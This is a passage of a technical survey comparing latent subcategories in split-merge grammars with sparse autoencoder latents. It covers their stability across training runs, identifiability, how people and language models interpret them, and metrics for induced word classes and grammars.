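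The product of eight grammars raised F1 from 90.2% to 91.8% on the English test set and from 80.3% to 84.5% on the German. Using more than eight helped little. Products also did better than sums. Two grammars that scored 91.2% and 90.7% on development sentences reached 91.7% when multiplied and 91.3% when added.

The improvement is evidence that the grammars differ. If they were the same grammar with its subcategories numbered differently, each tree would have the same probability under all of them, and multiplying those probabilities would never change which tree ranked first.

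Petrov's explanation is that each grammar had learned different constraints for ruling out bad trees. When Petrov trained grammars without smoothing, their product did not close the gap to the smoothed ones, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the product just smooths out unreliable estimates. Attempts to make the grammars more diverse failed. Two grammars trained on separate halves of the treebank scored 89.4% and 89.6%, and their product scored 90.9%, less than one grammar trained on the whole treebank.

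Narayan and Cohen (2015), in *Diversity in Spectral Learning for Natural Language Parsing*, had more success by deliberately varying the grammars. Their program describes each treebank node by the part of the tree below it and the part outside it, finds patterns that occur together in the two, and clusters the nodes into subcategories. They added random noise to these descriptions to produce different grammars. The noisy grammars were not good individually, but combining them raised F1 on development sentences from 86.5%, for one grammar without noise, to 88.8%. With a further program trained to choose among the proposed trees, the test scores were 90.18% for English and 83.38% for German. Noise probably worked better than halving the treebank because every grammar still had all the training trees.

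Narayan and Cohen measured diversity as the F1 score they would get by always picking the best tree that any grammar proposed. With 80 noisy grammars, this score was 95.8% to 96.0%, depending on the kind of noise. With 80 noiseless grammars that differed only in the random starting points of their clustering, it was also 95.8%. Random starts alone produced almost as much diversity as the added noise.

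### Whether more data would settle the categories

Training runs can reach different answers because the training algorithm fails to find the one that fits the data best, or because several answers fit equally well however much data there is. A model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters.

Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, call a model identifiable if, for almost every setting of its parameters, only finitely many settings produce the same observations. They allow more than one because *k* hidden categories can always be renumbered in *k*! ways.

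One of their examples is a model of two-word sentences in which one word depends on the other, its head, and either order is equally likely. With a vocabulary of two words, the model has three free parameters, which set the probabilities of the four possible pairs of head and dependent. But "a b" and "b a" are equally common whichever word is the head, so the sentence frequencies provide only two independent numbers, and one parameter remains undetermined even with unlimited text.

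To test larger models, Hsu and colleagues calculate how each observable probability changes when each parameter changes slightly. If some combination of parameter changes leaves all the observable probabilities unchanged, infinitely many parameter settings fit equally well. By this test, general PCFGs are not identifiable from sentences of three, four or five words, even if one knows the exact probability of every sentence. Restricted versions, in which a node's two children are chosen independently, are identifiable from sentences of three or four words upwards.

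This doesn't explain Petrov's 16 grammars, because Hsu and colleagues assume that the program sees only sentences. A treebank also supplies the trees and their coarse labels, which determine much more of the grammar. Narayan and Cohen mention an earlier algorithm that uses trees to recover a latent grammar's parameters up to a linear transformation. That is enough to calculate the probability of any tree, but it leaves the individual subcategories unknown. More likely, Petrov's grammars disagree because expectation-maximization stopped at different local maxima.

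### How many latents recur

Dictionaries disagree too. Measuring how much requires matching their latents, which have no common order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each latent with exactly one in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

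Two dictionaries with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner was 0.10. A single run can therefore miss categories that a person would find meaningful.

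Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, while longer training increased the overlap. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the proportion of latents that matched across seeds also fell with size, from 91.8% at 512 latents to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the largest dictionaries also had twice as many latents active at once. Petrov and colleagues reported the opposite for grammars in 2006. A grammar with more subcategories was thought to have room for every important distinction, whereas a larger dictionary seems to have more ways to divide up the same activity.

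Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

### Ninety-six dictionaries

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, went further and gave each latent its own measure of stability. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at once. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

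```
reappearance probability = (other runs with a match) / 95
```

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. Another 8% to 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5% of runs. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion words and word fragments.

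The effect of dictionary size was less regular than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. In an early layer of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% when the dictionary quadrupled in size. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable over a wide range of similarity thresholds, even though a language model can write plausible descriptions of latents from such a network. This is good evidence that reappearance depends on structure that GPT-2 acquired in training. But a stable latent need not be one of the network's own units. For example, the autoencoder's training objective favours absorption, so a latent for "starts with S" that misses *short* could reappear in every run.

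### Whether unstable latents are worthless

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much would be lost by discarding latents that fail to reappear. They switched off random sets of unstable and stable latents and measured the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of words and word fragments compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable set was then active about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable set. Removing it still had only a small effect, while removing the smaller stable set did much more harm.

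The unstable latents did share some structure across runs, however. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that unstable sets effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, while stable sets of the same size occupied about 80%. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also accounted well for the unstable sets in other runs. Separate runs may therefore cover the same region with different latents, much as two people can draw different axes on the same plane. But a region with about 60% of the dimensions is not very specific, since it would contain about 60% of the squared length of a random direction.

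Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show that this explanation can work. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A circle of weekdays could cause the same instability in a real network, because latents can divide the circle equally well from many starting points. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown every unstable latent arises this way.

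In some networks, the latents whose removal most worsens the language model's predictions are the least likely to reappear in another run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by this effect. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They trace this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the layer's activity, 97% in GPT-2. If *v* is that direction and *u* is perpendicular to it, both of length 1, an autoencoder can rebuild *v* in either of these ways:

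```
one latent along v:                      v
latents along v + u and v − u:           ½(v + u) + ½(v − u) = v
```

Any perpendicular *u* works, so each run can learn a different one. Removing one of the two latents leaves ½(*v* − *u*), which contains an unwanted −½*u*. In the models that Delisle and Tan checked, removing only the part of a latent outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. These latents matter because they cancel each other's errors, so a large effect on removal does not show that either one represents anything.

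The training objective of a TopK autoencoder doesn't favor one latent along *v* over two at an angle to it, as long as the autoencoder has active slots to spare. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because the two need more total activity. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that matched in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The fraction of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction barely changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387. As with F1 for grammars, nearly equal scores occurred with very different amounts of agreement between runs.

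Delisle and Tan's result concerns only about 1% of latents. Over the whole dictionary, important latents were slightly more likely to reappear, and in two Gemma-2 models, where one direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 reappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues also ran their masking tests on GPT-2, yet found unstable latents unimportant. One likely reason for the difference is that Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the activity before training. Delisle and Tan found that normalization reduces the distorting effect of the dominant direction in some published dictionaries.

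### What counts as the same category

These studies compare models in quite different ways:

| Study | What it compares | When two models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | F1 and numbers of subcategories | The values vary little |
| Petrov | Numbers and sizes of subcategories, and parsing errors | No matching of individual subcategories |
| Paulo and Belrose | Encoder weights and decoder directions | Same partner in both, with similarity of at least 0.7 |
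| Gerasimov and colleagues | Decoder directions | Nearest latent has similarity of at least 0.7 |

The average reappearance of 0.75 in GPT-2 is also the average share of latents that find a match in another run, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama. Their stricter rule probably explains little of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that using the nearest latent instead of a unique partner left the shared fraction almost unchanged, and Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches with either method. Differences between the language models, layers and dictionaries are a more likely cause. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

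Latents with similar directions may still be active on different text, since the encoder decides when a latent is active. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this for stable latents in Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The median correlation between the activity of matched latents was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The 0.7 threshold therefore seems to pick out latents that are active on the same text, although they could still have different effects on the language model.

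A similar test would be easy to run on grammars. Every grammar assigns subcategories to the same treebank nodes, so one could check whether subcategories from two grammars cover the same nodes. Petrov's comparison of sizes shows that the divisions differ, but not how much they overlap.

Most of these autoencoder studies probably overstate how much fully independent runs would agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all presented the training text in the same order every time and varied only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues expect the shared order to make latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google had started all the dictionaries in its Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, which may have helped other researchers match latents between layers.

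Training many dictionaries to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one run. Their classifier used six simple statistics and ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, reached 82%, while how often the latent was active reached only 61%. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to offer more alternatives.

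### Making separate runs agree

The type of autoencoder makes a considerable difference. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 with 16,384 latents:

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

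The L1 autoencoder has almost no unstable latents but reconstructs the network's activity least accurately, so choosing the most stable dictionary would leave out more of that activity.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to improve both at once. Suppose the input is exactly *a* times a latent's decoder direction *d*, and *e* is the latent's list of encoder weights. Leaving offsets and other latents aside, the encoder computes an activity of *a*(*e*·*d*), and the decoder returns *a*(*e*·*d*)*d*. This equals the input only if *e*·*d* = 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and in many dictionaries a sizeable group of latents has a value near zero. Brzozowski and Chung build the condition into the encoder:

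```
e = z + ((1 − z·d) / ‖d‖²) d
```

Training can adjust *z* freely, and *e*·*d* is always 1. In tests on Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, this setup made separately trained dictionaries more similar, improved reconstruction and left almost no latents permanently inactive. The similarity measure is an average over all latents, so we can't tell from it whether unstable latents became stable or every latent moved a little closer to its nearest match. Some of the increase in similarity could also come from having fewer inactive latents, whose directions are unlikely to match between runs.

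Brzozowski and Chung also dispute an earlier remedy, archetypal autoencoders, which tie latents to typical examples from the training data. They attribute the method's apparent stability to a shared starting point.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined dictionaries after training. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary built from the latents that reappeared least did worse than one started from random weights and trained equally briefly. On SAEBench, the pooled dictionary's score for automated interpretation rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its score for removing unwanted correlations fell from 0.269 to 0.258.

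The pooled dictionary keeps what most runs have in common, while Petrov's product keeps every grammar whole and benefits from constraints that only some of them learned. Petrov could use F1 to show that those differences helped parsing. The evidence for dictionaries is more indirect. During the further training, some of the pooled latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, and Gerasimov and colleagues infer that such directions can help reconstruction and are not merely random leftovers.

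## Reading the categories: inspection by people and by language models

Categories that change from one training run to the next may still make sense to a reader. Petrov and colleagues thought theirs did, and put the word "interpretable" in the title of their 2006 paper. As evidence, they closely examined one grammar after four split-merge cycles, listing the three most frequent words in each subcategory of nine part-of-speech tags. The lists cover 93 of the roughly 480 subcategories in a grammar of that size. They reported that in most cases they recognized either a classic subcategory or another division that made sense.

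### What the word lists contain

The personal pronouns are the clearest example. Their three subcategories have the top words *It, He, I*; *it, he, they*; and *it, them, him*. Petrov and colleagues read these as subject (nominative) pronouns at the start of a sentence, other subject pronouns, and object (accusative) pronouns. *It* has the same form as subject and object, so the grammar can separate the two uses only by context.

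The table groups some other lists by the kind of reading they allow, which is not a grouping that Petrov and colleagues made.

| Kind of reading | Top three words | Possible description |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic distinction | because, if, while | Subordinating conjunctions |
| | believes, means, thinks | Verbs that take a clause |
| | out, up, down | Particles, as in "ran out" |
| Practical or topical | Oct., Nov., Sept. | Months |
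| | Inc., Corp., Co. | Company suffixes |
| | The, Some, These | Capitalized determiners |
| None evident | Jr., Goldman, INC. | |
| | includes, owns, is | |
| | as, de, Up | |

Third-person verbs such as *gives* have 12 subcategories. Petrov and colleagues identify one each for *does*, *has* and *is*, one for the ambiguous *'s*, two for verbs of saying and thinking, and one for verbs like *wants*. Of the remaining five, *comes, goes, works* looks like a group of verbs without objects. *Expects, makes, calls* is harder to interpret, but each verb can take an object and then a further phrase about it, as in "calls it a mistake". The list doesn't show whether the grammar groups them for that reason.

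Within the IN tag, the grammar recovered much of the distinction between prepositions and subordinating conjunctions that the treebank leaves out. Petrov and colleagues also find a distinction between prepositions that mostly modify nouns, such as *of*, and those that mostly modify verbs, such as *from*. This second distinction is harder to see from the words alone, because *for* is among the top three words in four different lower-case subcategories.

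Some lists make sense only next to another list. One subcategory has *New, San, Wall* and another has *York, Francisco, Street*, the first and second words of names such as New York and Wall Street. Two of the determiner subcategories have the same top three words, *the, The, a*. The grammar treats these two differently, but the lists don't show how.

### Why phrases were harder to read

Petrov and colleagues write that for phrases they "can merely give illustrations". A phrase subcategory has no word list of its own. A reader can list its most frequent rules, but those rules consist of other numbered subcategories. For example, the first adverb phrase subcategory most often expands as RB-13 NP-2. RB-13 contains *up*, *down* and *off*, but to understand NP-2 the reader has to look up its rules, and then the subcategories in those rules.

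Many phrase subcategories also carry information between distant parts of a tree. S-12 occurs only at the top of a sentence's tree. It usually contains NP-8, which usually contains a capitalized pronoun or determiner. NP-8 therefore partly serves to connect the top of the tree with the capital letter on the first word. Someone looking for a shared meaning in a sample of NP-8 phrases would probably miss this, because the connection involves nodes above and below the phrase.

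A few cases are simpler. Inverted sentences, in which the verb precedes the subject, have two subcategories. One usually appears at the top of the parse tree and ends with punctuation, while the other appears inside a larger sentence without final punctuation. Two verb phrase subcategories separate main clauses, with verbs such as *said* and *reported*, from subordinate clauses, with verbs such as *did* and *began*. Possessive noun phrases are split between a subcategory for people and countries and one for organizations. Petrov and colleagues explain that people and countries more often possess the subject of a sentence, while organizations more often possess the object. They give no counts for this, and the pattern could reflect financial journalism more than English in general.

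### How far the reading can be trusted

Petrov and colleagues inspected only one grammar, and Petrov's later comparison of 16 grammars suggests that others would have divided some categories differently. Three words are also a small sample of a subcategory. The paper gives probabilities for some determiner subcategories, where the top three words account for 40% to 98% of all uses. Proper nouns have a much larger vocabulary, so their top three words probably account for far less.

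The people who built the grammar also judged its subcategories, and they were looking in particular for the distinctions that Klein and Manning had introduced by hand. They had no control, such as assigning every proper noun at random to one of 16 groups and printing the top three words of each group. Most of these random lists would look meaningless, but a few would probably suggest a theme. Three months would be very unlikely to top the same list by chance, so the subcategory of months is convincing without a control. But the claim about "most cases" needs one, because it depends on how often a willing reader finds a pattern in a group that has none.

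### Tests with an intruder

Topic model researchers developed a controlled test a few years later. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. Like grammar subcategories, topics come from training that favours likelihood, and researchers had usually shown that topics were meaningful by printing the most probable words in each.

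In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) mixed the five most probable words of a topic with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight paid workers then tried to pick out the intruder, and the topic's score was the share who succeeded. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, the intruder *apple* is easy to find. If the topic has no theme, the workers have to guess, and about one in six will be right.

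For one topic, seven of the eight workers chose *taxis* as the odd word out beside *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal* and *republican*, although *taxis* was one of the topic's top words. Someone just reading the list would probably have called the topic "legislation" and overlooked *taxis*.

A second test concerned documents. Workers saw a title, the first few sentences and four topics, three of which the model considered prominent in the document. They had to pick the fourth. The score for each answer is

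```
log(share of the real intruder / share of the topic the worker chose)
```

where the shares are the model's estimates for that document. If the real intruder has a share of 1% and the worker picks a topic with 20%, the score is log 0.05, or about −3. A correct answer scores 0.

Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that generally predicted held-out documents best scored worst with the workers. In the word test, models with higher held-out likelihood tended to have lower human scores. Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people.

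The trend rests on nine models for each collection, and part of it may have another explanation. The model that predicted best also allows topics to be related, so an intruder could come from a similar topic and be hard to spot even if both topics made sense. Still, the experiment is good evidence that we can't infer readability from likelihood. This matters for grammars because likelihood determines which subcategories are kept.

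The word test would need changes before anyone could use it on a grammar. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns and told workers to attend to meaning and ignore syntax and spelling. But many of the grammar's subcategories differ only in syntax or spelling, and some of the most readable ones are groups of proper nouns. Judges would have to see words in sentences, for example four in which *it* is an object and one in which it is a subject.

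Dictionaries are closer to topic models. Girrbach and Akata show that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty estimates the most probable mixture of topics under a particular topic model, in which many small contributions add up to the network's activity. The proof needs strong assumptions, such as independence between topics, but it gives a reason beyond the resemblance to apply the tests for topic models to dictionaries.

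### Descriptions written by language models

To interpret a latent or a neuron, people usually start with the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how this can mislead. In one set of sentences, the top examples for a neuron in the language model BERT suggested that it represented song titles. In another set, of more than 58,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples also seemed to share a pattern, but it had nothing to do with song titles.

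A dictionary can have far too many latents for people to read. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most researchers now adapt for latents, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes its steps. Researchers run 50,000 texts through the network and collect the 20 on which a neuron is most active. GPT-4 writes a short description of the neuron from these texts. Another copy of GPT-4, given only the description, predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of further texts. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity.

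Bills and colleagues applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, most of them for neurons that were not very interesting. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Low scores were to be expected because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Latents score much higher, which has been one of the main arguments for autoencoders.

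These scores depend heavily on the choice of test texts. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on *stop* only after *don't* or *won't*. Suppose 10 of every 100 occurrences of *stop* follow one of those words. The description "the word *stop*" then has a recall of 100%, because it covers every active case, but a precision of only 10%. If the test consists of the latent's top examples and some random texts, the description will look almost perfect, because few random texts contain *stop*.

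Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, make the same point about human ratings of image neurons. Raters who see only the strongest examples measure only recall. Bills and colleagues knew of the problem and also reported scores on random texts, where their descriptions did worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* includes a similar check for latents. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all and only the texts that fitted GPT-4's descriptions, and found high error rates even for the most confident descriptions.

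### Plausible descriptions from random networks

A description can also be accurate without showing that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether the marked words in a text activated the latent. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores on these judgments overlapped between the trained network and the random ones.

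These are some of the latents from the random networks:

| Word that activates the latent | Where it occurred | Start of the description |
|---|---|---|
| small | Small dogs, a "small" version | Adjectives describing size |
| trainers | Tennis coaches, medical simulators, running shoes | People who train others |
| Stark | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | Individuals or entities with authority over something |

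The top examples suggest that each latent simply detects a string of letters. Random weights can produce such latents because a word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. The weights scramble the numbers the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still pick out the word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell to near chance.

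"Adjectives describing size" is the most worrying description because it sounds like a concept. It would pass a test on the latent's own examples, and only a test on other words for size, such as *large*, would show that it is wrong. Readers could make a similar error with grammars. The subcategory with the top words *largest, latest, biggest* looks like one for size, apart from *latest*, but its members may share only their place in the tree.

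Heap and colleagues don't conclude that trained networks lack meaningful latents. They also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, while latents in random networks were mostly active on one word or a few. Some latents in the trained network were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Such latents are better evidence that the network learned something than a high average score is. The scores also separated trained from random networks more clearly in small models.

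Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the dictionary. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. They report an automated interpretation score of 0.87 for these restricted dictionaries and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

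The third version is less random than it sounds. If a direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) can still come from learning. Its encoder can also learn when the latent should be active, and descriptions depend mainly on that. The result shows that the score is a poor measure of the directions' quality, but it is weaker evidence that the latents' patterns of activity are arbitrary.

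### People as judges of latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test so that nobody has to write a description. A judge sees five short texts with some words highlighted. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the judge has to pick out the fifth, which doesn't activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

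Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Most of these latents therefore have a pattern that a person can recognize, though it looks clearer in the strongest activations than it does overall.

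Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for the latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. It generally did worse than the people, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people cannot see. The scores for individual latents are less certain because some had only eight human trials, and someone who guesses will get at least three of eight right about 20% of the time.

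Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the opposite error, in which a latent is inactive on texts that fit its pattern. They showed a language model texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones, then measured how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

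The new texts might simply have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues ran a blind test. Annotators compared texts with a latent's known examples, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts that activate the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Generated texts that failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
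| Generated texts for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

People therefore could hardly tell the failures from the real examples. This is strong evidence that a latent can have an accurate description and still miss cases that fit the description, as happens in feature absorption. The problem was uncommon in this sample, affecting 6% of well-described latents. But the sample came from a dictionary with a million latents, and Tian and colleagues had excluded about four-fifths of the latents they drew, mainly because those latents were rare or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples.

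Other studies use people mainly to check a language model's scores. In Jin and colleagues' study, three annotators each made 450 predictions about 30 latents. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and automated scores was lower, at 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the interpretations of 40 latents without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865, and the automated score agreed with their pass-or-fail decisions on over 92% of latents. However, the researchers rated plausibility, and the descriptions from random networks show that a plausible description can be wrong.

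### What a sound test needs

The categories in the test should be a random sample, since a researcher who chooses them tends to choose clear ones. The examples of each category should also be a random sample, with weak activations as well as strong ones. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the language model five of a latent's strongest examples and five random ones, because the strongest are often nearly identical and lead the model to describe their literal wording and miss anything broader.

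Negative examples need as much care. Delisle and Tan test descriptions on random texts where the latent is inactive, and also on harder texts where it is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. For the latent that responds to *stop* after *don't*, the harder texts could well include other uses of *stop*, and the broad description would then fail.

A control shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find. It can be a network with random weights, a random grouping of words, or texts that belong to a different latent. The test material must also not reveal the answer. Paulo and Belrose highlighted random words in the intruder, so a judge might identify it because the highlighting followed no pattern, without knowing what the latent responds to. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a protein model, avoids part of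 this problem by copying a real pattern of marks onto the intruder. However, the latent was still active somewhere in the supposed intruder in 5.8% of the 5,640 trials.

Judges should be blind to the expected answer, and several should judge each case. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among paid raters. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 of the others. A good description of a rare concept would then look poor. To correct for this, Oikarinen and colleagues combine several ratings of each image and account for the error rate and the rarity of the concept.

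Petrov and colleagues' reading meets few of these conditions. They chose the grammar at random, and their lists include every subcategory of the nine tags, even the ones that make no sense. But the lists contain only the most frequent words, and they used no control or blind judge.

### Inspection as a source of hypotheses

One can reply that inspection is still a good way to get ideas, even though it was never meant to prove anything. This is a strong reply. Few people would have thought to ask whether the possessives of companies and countries occur in different parts of a sentence, and now anyone with the treebank can check by counting. Chang and colleagues also regard their results as support for using topics to explore a collection of texts, even though some topics failed the test.

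One can check a description of a latent by writing new texts that fit it and seeing whether they activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website about latents. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description didn't activate it at all. Texts written from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Bills and colleagues likewise found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded.

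Even a description that passes such checks covers only when a unit is active, not what the unit does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might help the network predict a capital letter or count sentences, and its activity would be the same in both cases. A subcategory's role in a grammar is easier to determine, because the rules specify which subcategories can appear together and how probable each combination is.

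## Tests where the right categories are known

Someone who interprets a latent or a subcategory can misdescribe it without noticing. If the correct categories are available from another source, a program can count the mistakes. Researchers have run such tests with linguists' tags, undisputed facts about spelling, and artificial data with built-in categories.

### Two scores for learned word classes

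In part-of-speech induction, a program receives untagged text and sorts the words into numbered classes. The classes have no names, so scoring them against a treebank's tags requires a rule for matching classes to tags.

Many-to-one accuracy gives each class the tag that is most common among its words, then counts the share of words whose class now has the right tag. Several classes can receive the same tag. This is convenient, but it makes the score rise with the number of classes. Take four nouns (*cat*, *car*, *dog*, *sun*) and four verbs (*come*, *do*, *say*, *see*), and suppose a program groups them by their first letters, which have nothing to do with parts of speech:

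| Grouping | Classes | Many-to-one accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words together | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| By first letter | 3 | 62.5% | 0.05 |
| By first two letters | 6 | 87.5% | 0.43 |
| Every word alone | 8 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Nouns and verbs | 2 | 100% | 1 |

With three classes, the C class (*cat*, *car*, *come*) counts as nouns and gets two words right, the S class counts as verbs and gets two right, and the D class gets one of its two words right. The total is five out of eight. Splitting a class can never lower this score, because each part can keep the old tag if no other tag does better. Many-to-one accuracy is therefore a fair comparison only between programs with the same number of classes. Training likelihood has the same weakness.

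V-measure also penalizes unnecessary classes. It is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

```
homogeneity  = 1 − H(tag | class) / H(tag)
completeness = 1 − H(class | tag) / H(class)
```

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a tag or a class, and the vertical bar means that the other is already known. Homogeneity is 1 when every class contains only one tag, and completeness is 1 when every tag falls into only one class. If each word has its own class, homogeneity is 1 but completeness is only 1/3, because identifying one of eight classes takes three bits, and two are still needed when the tag is known.

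The number of classes also affects V-measure, as the rise from 0.05 to 0.43 shows, though the tiny example exaggerates the effect. With a million words, each in a class of its own, and two equally common tags, V-measure would be about 0.1, while many-to-one accuracy would still be 100%.

### Grammars learned from sentences alone

Grammar induction is harder because the program must learn the trees as well. In *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019) gave a program the Penn Treebank's sentences without trees, tags, capital letters or punctuation. The grammar had 30 categories for phrases and 60 for words, all unnamed at the start, and training favoured rules that made the sentences most probable.

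A PCFG with a separate number for each rule's probability had an F1 below 35%, worse than the 39.5% scored by always branching to the right. F1 here ignores the labels and checks only which words the tree groups together. Kim and colleagues then gave every category a list of numbers and had a neural network calculate the rule probabilities from these lists. This kept the same assumptions about language but raised the average F1 over four runs to 50.8%. In their compound grammar, an additional list of numbers for each sentence adjusts all the rule probabilities, so that, for example, the verb *watched* can make a film more likely as the object. This raised the average to 55.2%. The highest possible F1 is 84.3%, because these grammars split every phrase into exactly two parts and the annotators did not always do so.

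Some of the phrase categories matched the treebank's. The most frequent one, for instance, mostly covered prepositional phrases. But Kim and colleagues measured this match only on phrases that the grammar had grouped correctly, so the categories look cleaner than they are in use. The grammar found 75% of the annotators' noun phrases and 42% of their verb phrases.

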